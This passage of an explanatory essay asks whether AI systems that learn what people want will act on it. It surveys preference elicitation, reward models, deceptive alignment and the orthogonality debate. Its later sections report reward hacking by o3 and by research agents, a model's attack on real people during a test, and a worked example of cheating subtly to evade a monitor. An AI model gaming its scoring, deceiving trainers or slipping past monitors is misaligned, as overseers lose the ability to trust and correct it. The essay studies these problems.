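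The second objection still applies, since a model could learn how people write about their wants without learning what they want. The model also learns most about people who write a lot. Text prediction is only one objective, and it uses data that people produced, so we can infer little from its success about what an AI trained to collect apples would learn.

### How much a pretrained model holds

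The best test of what text alone provides uses models with no later training on human ratings. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had such a model label pairs of replies according to which was more helpful and harmless, without showing it any human labels. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled pairs) − number of contradictions

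where xᵢ is a pair of replies, yᵢ is its label and α is a constant. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that they all follow one concept. The second term penalises labels that rank A above B and also B above A. Without it, the search almost always ended with the same label on every pair.

The search starts from a few random labels and adds or corrects one at a time. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the resulting labels. The fine-tuned model agreed with the majority of four human judges on 68.0% of test pairs, compared with 65.5% for the same model fine-tuned on labels from individual people. Asking the pretrained model directly often did no better than guessing, so it contained usable information about human judgements that direct questions did not bring out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers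 a theoretical explanation of why such methods can work without feedback.

The method fails on preferences that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The labels matched this reader's taste no better than chance. A model that has learned common preferences from text still has to be told about one person's unusual ones.

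### A reward function in the model's probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict text already contains a reward function. They treat writing as a series of decisions in which the situation s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. The network gives every possible token a score f(s, a), called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

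π(a | s) = exp( f(s, a) / α ) / Σ exp( f(s, a′) / α )

Here α is a constant, and the sum covers all possible next tokens a′. Training adjusts the logits to make the text people wrote as probable as possible. One form of inverse reinforcement learning solves the same problem. It assumes people usually choose actions with high Q-values, and finds the Q-values that make their observed choices most probable. The logits can therefore serve as Q-values.

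A Q-value includes all later reward, so subtracting the value of the next situation, V(s′), leaves the reward for the token itself:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where V(s) = α log Σ exp( f(s, a′) / α ). When one adds up the rewards for a whole reply, the V terms cancel except for the first, which is the same for every reply to a given prompt. A reply's reward is therefore α times its log-probability, plus a constant. If α is 1 and the model gives one reply a probability of 0.2 and another 0.05, the usual formula for turning rewards into choices implies that people would prefer the first 80% of the time.

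The mathematics is sound, but the result is very close to the trivial reward function that Rawat and Rust describe, which rewards people for whatever they already tend to do. Interpreting it as what people want requires assuming that the training text is close to the best that people could have written, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes explicit. Much of the text on the internet doesn't meet that standard. A popular misconception can easily be more probable than a little-known correction, and would then earn more reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same derivation but more modestly describes the recovered reward as a measure of the data's logical consistency.

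Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a set of paired replies in which one is better. It picked the better reply 70.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models that other developers had trained on preference data. This is a tie, and the details vary:

| Type of pair | Reward from the model's own probabilities | Best trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7% | 69.5% |
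| Mathematics | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Code | 53.2% | 54.5% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| Hardest pairs of all types | 49.4% | 46.6% |

The test is weaker evidence about pretraining than the paper's title suggests, because it used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions and give replies people like. Some of the 70.2% may come from that training rather than from pretraining.

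A second experiment gives better evidence of whose preferences the model holds. When instructed to judge as an academic would, the model picked the preferred reply on 76.9% of academic questions but only 52.6% of entertainment questions. With an instruction about entertainment, it picked the preferred reply on 72.1% of entertainment questions and 30.4% of academic questions. The model seems to hold information about several groups' tastes, and the prompt determines which it applies.

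### Different models, different values

Text doesn't teach every model the same human values, so it matters which model a developer starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and friendship. The pretrained models already differed in the same way.

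The researchers then trained their own reward models on the same human preference data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 human comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Another group's models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have helped preserve it.

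The Gemma and Llama models are more alike on relationships than on achievement and freedom. On average, words about relationships filled five of the ten highest places for Gemma and nearly four for Llama, while words about achievement and freedom filled none for Gemma and about two for Llama. This fits Wentworth's later view that what people care about is easier to learn than how much they care about each thing. But it means a reward taken from a pretrained model reflects the choice of model as well as the preferences of the people who wrote the text.

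### Asking a model and reading its activations

One can get a judgement from a model either by asking it a question and using its answer (or the probability it gives to "yes"), or by reading its activations with a probe, as Wichers did.

Asking the model is flexible, because the person asking can specify whose preferences matter and in what sense. But the answer depends on the wording of the question and on what training has taught the model to write. A chatbot that learned to get high ratings by flattering people may also flatter when someone asks it to judge. A probe reads the model's internal state instead of its answer, but a researcher has to specify what to look for, either with labelled examples or through an assumption about how the model stores the information.

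Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes the second option. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its denial get confident, opposite scores. When Wen and colleagues applied it to the pairs of replies, it reached only 53%, compared with 68% for their own method, which relies on the model's answers. In Sobotka's games, probes usually did better than the models' answers, but they were trained on correct labels. Outside games, *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on labeled internal representations could tell good reasoning from bad in several subject areas, although correct reasoning is an easier target than what people want.

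### The bootstrapping proposal

Wichers wanted to do more than detect a simulated human's anger. He proposed using the agent's knowledge to correct its objective, in four steps:

1. Train an agent on an imperfect reward, such as apples collected, in an environment that contains people.
2. Label a small number of situations according to whether people's preferences are satisfied, and train a probe to predict the labels from the agent's activations.
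3. Replace the original reward with the probe's output and continue training.
4. Extract the preferences again from the improved agent, and repeat.

If the agent's network has already organised its experience in a useful way, a few labels might be enough to locate the relevant information. Step 3 would also remove a weakness of the original claim, which is that an agent that collects apples has reason to learn only the preferences that affect apples. An agent rewarded for satisfying people would gain from learning more of their preferences, at least as far as the probe can recognise them.

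Wichers carried out only the first two steps. He did not train an agent on the extracted reward, which he left to future work, so his results don't show that the loop improves anything.

If the probe is used as the reward and reads the activations of the agent in training, the agent can score higher by changing those activations until the probe's output indicates a contented human. Developers can prevent this by computing the reward from a frozen copy of the network, but the reward then won't reflect what the agent learns from new experience until someone repeats the extraction.

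Repeating the process may not help either. Li and colleagues show that a reward taken from a model's own probabilities can improve the model for at most one round. That round makes the model the best policy for the reward, so a new reward extracted from it is one it already satisfies. Wichers's loop avoids this limit only if the agent learns something new about people between rounds, or if people add labels.

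Wen and colleagues used language models to complete the step that Wichers left open. They applied their search to a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the first did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A third reward model produced these scores, so they don't measure how satisfied users would have been.

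### Constitutional AI

Companies had already adopted a related procedure. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a language model criticise and revise its own replies using them. After fine-tuning on the revisions, the model compared pairs of replies and chose the one that followed a principle better. Those choices became training data for a reward model, which guided reinforcement learning. People still rated replies for helpfulness, and the method begins with ordinary training on human feedback, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

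As in Wichers's loop, a model's knowledge of people becomes the reward for its successor. But here the model learns about people from text, not by pursuing an unaligned objective among them, and the developers obtain this knowledge by prompting the model. The written principles also serve a purpose he intended for his labels. A principle as short as "Choose the less harmful reply" is useful only because the model has already learned what people usually count as harm.

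Anthropic went further in this direction with *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which replaces the list of principles with a document explaining how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write example conversations and rank replies. Applying an explanation takes more understanding than following a rule, so this approach depends even more on what the model learned in pretraining. Anthropic decides which values go into the document.

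Wen and colleagues suggest that their search could supply the labels for each principle in such a constitution. They add that people would still have to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended.

### Agents exploit errors in a learned reward

A reward model that is right about almost everything can still be a bad target. Suppose it scores 99% of possible replies correctly but gives its top score to the other 1%, which are nonsense. A random reply has only a 1% chance of being nonsense. But if an agent generates 500 such replies and submits the one with the highest score, there is a 99% chance that at least one is nonsense and gets submitted.

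Christiano, Leike and colleagues encountered this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, a network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. When the network stopped receiving new comparisons, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Wichers cited this kind of exploitation as a reason to want a reward that generalises better.

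A probe has the same weakness. If a probe meant to detect the residents' annoyance has instead learned to detect blocked driveways, a robot rewarded by that probe could get a perfect score while parked across the entrance to a block of flats.

Developers now usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, by maximising

E[ R ] − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the learned reward, π₀ is the model before this training, β sets the strength of the limit, and D is the same measure of divergence that kept Diplodocus close to human play. This keeps the model near the kind of replies on which its reward model is accurate. It doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and a model can exploit some of them without going far. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite evidence that training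 on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

Li and colleagues warn of another risk, that a model trained on rewards it generates itself could amplify any biases it learned from text. They propose occasional human feedback to correct this.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

A second obstacle is getting a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of a camera. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have represented the theft.

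The obvious method is to add a "reporter" to the network and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence, hoping it will also answer harder ones correctly. But at least two kinds of reporter would fit the training data perfectly. A direct translator converts what the system represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in every case that people understand, and different answers exactly when people are fooled. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does.

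Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the result truthfully. A simulator of an ordinary viewer would then get some answers wrong. A simulator of a more careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would get them all right, but it would fail once the AI system found a trick that no human could think of. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so this possibility counts against a method even if it is unlikely.

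For preferences, a human simulator would report how satisfied the labelers would believe someone is. Suppose reviewers watch videos of the robot's street and mark whether the residents look content. A readout trained on their marks might learn to detect contentment or to predict the reviewers' opinion. If it predicted their opinion, a robot rewarded by it would have an incentive to keep any annoyance it caused out of the camera's view. Preferences are also harder than the diamond case, because people agree less about what someone would want on reflection than about what it means for a diamond to be in a room.

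Nobody has found a general solution. Canavan and colleagues tested current methods of both kinds, asking and reading, on Llama models. Some methods used no labels, and one applied a probe trained on easy questions to harder ones, much as in the vault. The methods worked much less well when something else in the text was more prominent than the truth. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem also reduced accuracy.

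In another test, the researchers mixed mathematics with statements about what is politically right. A good method would assign high confidence to its answers on the mathematics and low confidence to those on the politics, where there is no agreed answer. The methods often assigned high confidence to both. Using such a readout as a reward would push a model towards one side of a dispute as if that side were a matter of fact. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

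### Weak labels and strong models

The third obstacle is that labels may come from people who understand less than the model does. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by letting a small model play the part of the people. It labelled examples, a much larger model trained on those labels, and the researchers measured

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

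where "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small one's labels, "supervisor" is the small model's own accuracy, and "ceiling" is what the large model achieves with correct labels. A value of 0 means that the large model has only matched its supervisor, and 1 means that the weak labels cost it nothing.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's ceiling. It recovered nearly 80% when training also reinforced its own confident answers. On predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, large models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If the labels were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 75%, recovering 10% of the gap would raise accuracy to only 61.5%.

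This was partly because the large models copied their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference data often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Training a chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next, helped with chess puzzles but not with preferences. The figure was low even though these models had been trained on a great deal of human writing, which, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, may make their knowledge easier to bring out than a superhuman system's would be.

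In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a much higher figure with small Qwen models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code.

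The 97% is less certain because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to find the correct label, another case of agents exploiting the measure meant to guide them.

The team then tried one of the successful methods, though not the best one, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real preference data. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The method used the pretrained model's own predictions of which reply was better to correct the weak labels, and on this data the signal in those predictions was too faint to correct much. The researchers suspect they prompted the model in the wrong way, since they had it choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first.

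## Whether an agent that knows what people want will act on it

An AI that knows what people want will act on that knowledge only if it cares about what they want. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to act on it anyway, in which case developers wouldn't have to turn the knowledge into a reward. They argue that an AI able to outwit everyone on Earth would understand that people who asked it to make them happy didn't want to be drugged. It probably would understand that, but it could still drug them if it didn't care what they meant.

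### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument for separating knowledge from motivation is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from the same paper as his account of instrumental convergence. It holds that an agent could have almost any final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake), however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A highly intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting sand as for helping people.

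He draws some support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, the delivery robot could believe that blocking a driveway upsets a resident and still have no motive to move. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them.

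Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with objective moral truths. He allows that a fully rational agent might recognise moral facts and want to act on them, but a system could lack that kind of rationality and still be very powerful. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

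The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system any goal we like would be easy in practice. We also can't infer from it how often training will produce an agent that knows what people want and ignores it. An AI copied from a human brain, for example, might inherit human motives along with human knowledge.

Bostrom's paper describes a way in which knowledge of people could lead an agent to adopt their preferences. An agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. One exception he lists is that others may be able to see the agent's goals and treat it accordingly. Suppose residents let the delivery robot use a private road, which lets it deliver 5 more parcels a day, only if it really cares about keeping their driveways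 clear. If caring about the driveways means delivering 2 fewer parcels a day, the robot still gains 3 by changing its goals. But if it could fake the change, it would gain all 5. Nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably, so this exception gives present systems little reason to adopt people's preferences.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is pessimistic about alignment, applied the same distinction to AI design in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). In his example, someone asks a genie to fulfil her values, with terrible results. The genie may have understood her perfectly, but its goals didn't include doing what she meant.

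Much of the essay is about when a system gets its goals. Programmers have to set the first ones while they understand human values imperfectly and before the system is clever enough to help. By the time it understands those values better than they do, it already has its goals. It may then realise that its programmers would have wanted to give it different ones, but that gives it no reason to correct their mistake. Telling it to become good once it is clever enough doesn't help, because the programmers would still have to specify what counts as good.

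This argument assumes that an AI acquires its goals before it understands what people want. Language models reverse that order, since they learn about people from text before developers train them to behave as assistants. So a model may understand what its trainers mean while they are still shaping its motives. Its understanding then doesn't come too late, but the later training still has to make the model care about what people want.

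### Why failure corrects beliefs more reliably than goals

Bensinger later wrote that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences, which he gave as a reason to expect knowledge to come more easily than good motives. Suppose a bridge on the delivery route is closed. The table gives invented numbers of parcels delivered per day by two robots, one that cares only about parcels and one that cares about the residents.

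| What the robot cares about | Believes the bridge is open | Knows the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 40 | 50 |
| Residents | 38 | 48 |

Correcting the robot's false belief lets it deliver 10 more parcels, whichever goal it has. A robot that cares about residents delivers 2 fewer, because it spends time keeping driveways clear. Rewarding the robot for parcels therefore favours the true belief and the wrong goal.

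Critics replied that training is part of the reality an AI faces, and designers decide what to penalize. If designers take off 3 points a day for complaints, the robot that cares only about parcels scores 47 when it blocks driveways freely, and the one that cares about residents scores 48. Training then favours the better goal. But a robot that blocks driveways only when nobody is home might deliver 49 parcels without a complaint. It would outscore both and know more about the residents' routines than either.

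So the critics are right that training can correct goals, but it does so only where a bad goal affects something the designers measure. The closed bridge, by contrast, slows the robot down even if no designer knows about it.

Bensinger also argued that abilities tend to reinforce one another in a way that values don't. Better reasoning helps with physics, economics and psychology at once, but a system that has acquired half of human values is under no general pressure to acquire the rest. His critics expected training to supply that pressure. For example, a system that had learned never to lie would lose points for telling a murderer where his victim was hiding, and would learn the exception. The critics seem right about cases that trainers think to include and can judge.

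### Internalising a goal or modelling it

The hardest case for training is an agent that behaves well for the wrong reason. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses this case by considering training that produces a system with its own objective, which may differ from the one the training rewards. Information about the rewarded objective can enter such a system in two ways.

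Training can adjust the system's own objective until it matches the rewarded one, which is called internalisation. Alternatively, the system can learn from its inputs what its trainers reward, much as it might learn that a bridge is closed. This is called modelling, and what the system does with that knowledge depends on its own objective. That objective might refer to the model, as in "do whatever my trainers are after". It might also be unrelated, such as computing digits of pi, and the system might please its trainers only so that they don't change its objective.

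Hubinger and colleagues call a system deceptively aligned if it pursues the training objective only to avoid being changed by training. Such a system must care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training will change it if it scores badly, and expect that threat to end eventually. Until then, it can behave identically to a system that has internalised the objective, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart.

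They also suggest that modelling may be the easier route when a system's inputs are full of information about the goal. A system that has to predict people needs a model of them anyway, and building the same information into its objective would duplicate it. The claim that an agent among people will learn their preferences describes modelling. The agent learns about people because they affect its success, but this learning does not change its objective.

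### The dispute over GPT-4

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should lead MIRI's researchers to think alignment is easier than they once thought. He did not claim that they had expected AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

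Barnett separates two tasks: producing an explicit function that can judge how good an outcome is about as well as an ordinary person can, and making an AI care about maximising that function. He argues that MIRI's researchers had described both as hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first. He stresses that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer, whereas another AI might understand values but keep silent or lie about them.

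Barnett supports his history with MIRI's own examples. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because its instruction to fill a cauldron omits everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett reads this as a story about badly specified goals. He reads Bensinger's genie essay similarly, pointing out that the genie cares all too much about the goal it received.

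Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because the AI's preferences have to capture it. The AI's predictions have to capture it too, but that is easier to achieve. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but don't address the reason it can't.

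Another objection was that a few lines of code could also tell an AI to phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the AI's plans, while a language model could be part of the system and judge each step using the system's own concepts. A better objection to Barnett is probably that an agent trained to maximise such a function could exploit its errors, as agents do with other learned rewards.

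Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to understand language so well so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. How much it should change estimates of the difficulty of alignment depends on what training has to rule out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that specifying "do what people want" takes 5,000 bits in a system without useful concepts, and specifying "finish the task by any means" takes 1,000. In a system that already has both concepts, specifying these goals only requires referring to the concepts, which takes 30 and 20 bits respectively.

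If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the worse goal still starts out 1,024 times as likely as the better one. Suppose that advantage halves with each training example in which the two goals lead to different actions and the trainers reward the better action. Then ten examples make the two goals equally likely, whereas the first system would have needed 4,000. Under these assumptions, Barnett is right that the knowledge helps a great deal.

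Training examples can't rule out every rival goal, though. An agent whose goal is to do whatever its trainers reward will give the rewarded answer every time, so no example can distinguish it from an agent with the intended goal. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, which suggests that this is a realistic possibility.

### Whether human concepts shape motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the strongest recent case that early knowledge affects motivation. He agrees that a system can know what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean without being motivated by them. But he argues that these concepts are more likely to shape its motives if it has them early.

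Pessimists often compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured sex because it led to reproduction. People who learn this go on using contraceptives without regret. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, gives this as a case of understanding what a process "intended" and being unmoved. Carlsmith replies that evolution could not make people care about spreading their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. If an AI starts with the relevant concepts, its trainers can try to make it care about them, which evolution could not do.

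Carlsmith also notes that fairly basic training has produced models that behave well in many situations the training didn't cover. He complains that pessimists often count each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the successes as evidence that it is easy. Even the worrying failures have mostly involved goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding harm. He still expects the motives of AIs built with current methods to be strange in important ways, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems cleverer than people. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, but was speaking for himself.

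It was partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that good behaviour in 95% of cases doesn't make an AI 95% good. Suppose it picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" because the idea is common in its training text. It might grant every wish, and so kill everyone the first time someone wished for it. It might hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematode worms as people. They think most ways of caring a little about people would not go well for people.

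They accept that nobody would have to list every human desire. An AI could in principle have a goal that refers to what people are trying to do, and use its knowledge to fill in the rest. But they doubt that current training is precise enough to produce such a goal.

The two sides also differ over how much of what humans want an AI would have to adopt. Carlsmith wants an AI that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power, not one that could safely run the world alone. He thinks its motives could be somewhat wrong without disaster, just as an image classifier that fails on odd pictures can still be reliable enough to use. Such an AI would need to act on only a few human wishes, including the wish to be able to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that accepting correction matters more than having every value right, but they expect this willingness to be hard to preserve as systems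 become more capable.

### Models that know users would object

Until recently, agents that exploited their reward usually did not know that people would object, like the program that drove its boat in circles for points. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a model that did know. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 tasks in programming and AI research. One task was to write a fast program, whose output the scoring software would compare with a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that found the answer in the scoring software, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

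o3 gave this answer after the fact, and the question may have prompted it to consider something it had ignored while working, so a second test is more informative. METR added instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times, counting how often o3 planned to cheat. Asking it to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs (80%) with the original wording and in 19 (95%) when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase may be chance, but a lack of information about what the designer wanted clearly wasn't why o3 planned to cheat. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real consequences.

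METR gives several reasons for caution. On some tasks, o3 reliably judged that its tricks matched what users wanted. It may have treated other tasks as games in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge, and the story about helping scientists was probably easy to recognise as artificial. Still, people who attempted METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

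How often o3 cheated also depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks and about 30% on another. In the second collection, it could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have given it the idea, and the tasks were perhaps harder. Its general understanding of users was presumably the same in both, so something else explains the difference. The low rate doesn't prove good motives, because even an agent that cheats at every opportunity will look honest on tasks that offer none.

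*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a cyberattack on real people. In simulated reruns, it often attacked even when it judged, in response to separate questions, that doing so would cause harm.

Such gaps have at least two possible explanations. A model may know what people want but fail to use that knowledge during a long task, as the language models in Sobotka's games often failed to act on what they had inferred. Or it may consider people's wishes but give more weight to a high score. METR's instructions were in effect reminders, and they barely helped, which counts against simple forgetfulness in that task. The reward-seeking results for o3 also fit the second explanation better.

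### What different training might change

These failures don't show that every model with such knowledge will ignore it. o3 had at least two kinds of training, one that rewarded it for solving problems and another that rewarded it for doing what people wanted. METR suggests that its tests looked more like the first kind. If so, o3 may have learned to respect users' wishes in conversation without learning to do so in long programming tasks. Training it to respect users' wishes in more varied settings might stop the cheating.

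Such training would have to avoid teaching the model to hide its cheating. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of obvious cheating and 10% of subtle cheating, and an undetected cheat earns 1 point while a detected one loses 1. Obvious cheating then averages −0.8 points and subtle cheating +0.8, so a model that can predict what the monitor will catch would score higher by cheating subtly. METR recommends using a monitor to find loopholes in the scoring program and then closing them, instead of penalising the model whenever the monitor catches it.

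Some evidence suggests that how a model is trained matters more than how capable it is. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested on a set of cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect how often a model cheats. More capable models presumably understand better what a task's designer wants, so if that understanding brought the motivation to comply, they should have cheated less. The comparison is rough, because the models differed in many ways besides ability and the tasks already asked them to break into systems.

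All of these models also differ from the agent in the original claim because their developers trained them, at least in part, to do what people want. They still sometimes acted against wishes they could describe. Even if it learned what people wanted, an agent trained only to collect apples would have less reason than o3 to act on that knowledge, except where doing so brought more apples.

A direct test would start with three copies of one pretrained model, so that all had the same knowledge of people. Researchers could train the first only on an unaligned objective, the second on the same tasks with penalties for ignoring the user's wishes, and the third to follow those wishes only in conversation. They would check that each copy could still say what users wanted, and compare how the copies behaved on long tasks where following users' wishes would lower the score. If the third copy followed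 users' wishes in conversation but followed them no more than the first did on the long tasks, that would support METR's suggestion that training in conversation doesn't carry over to such tasks.
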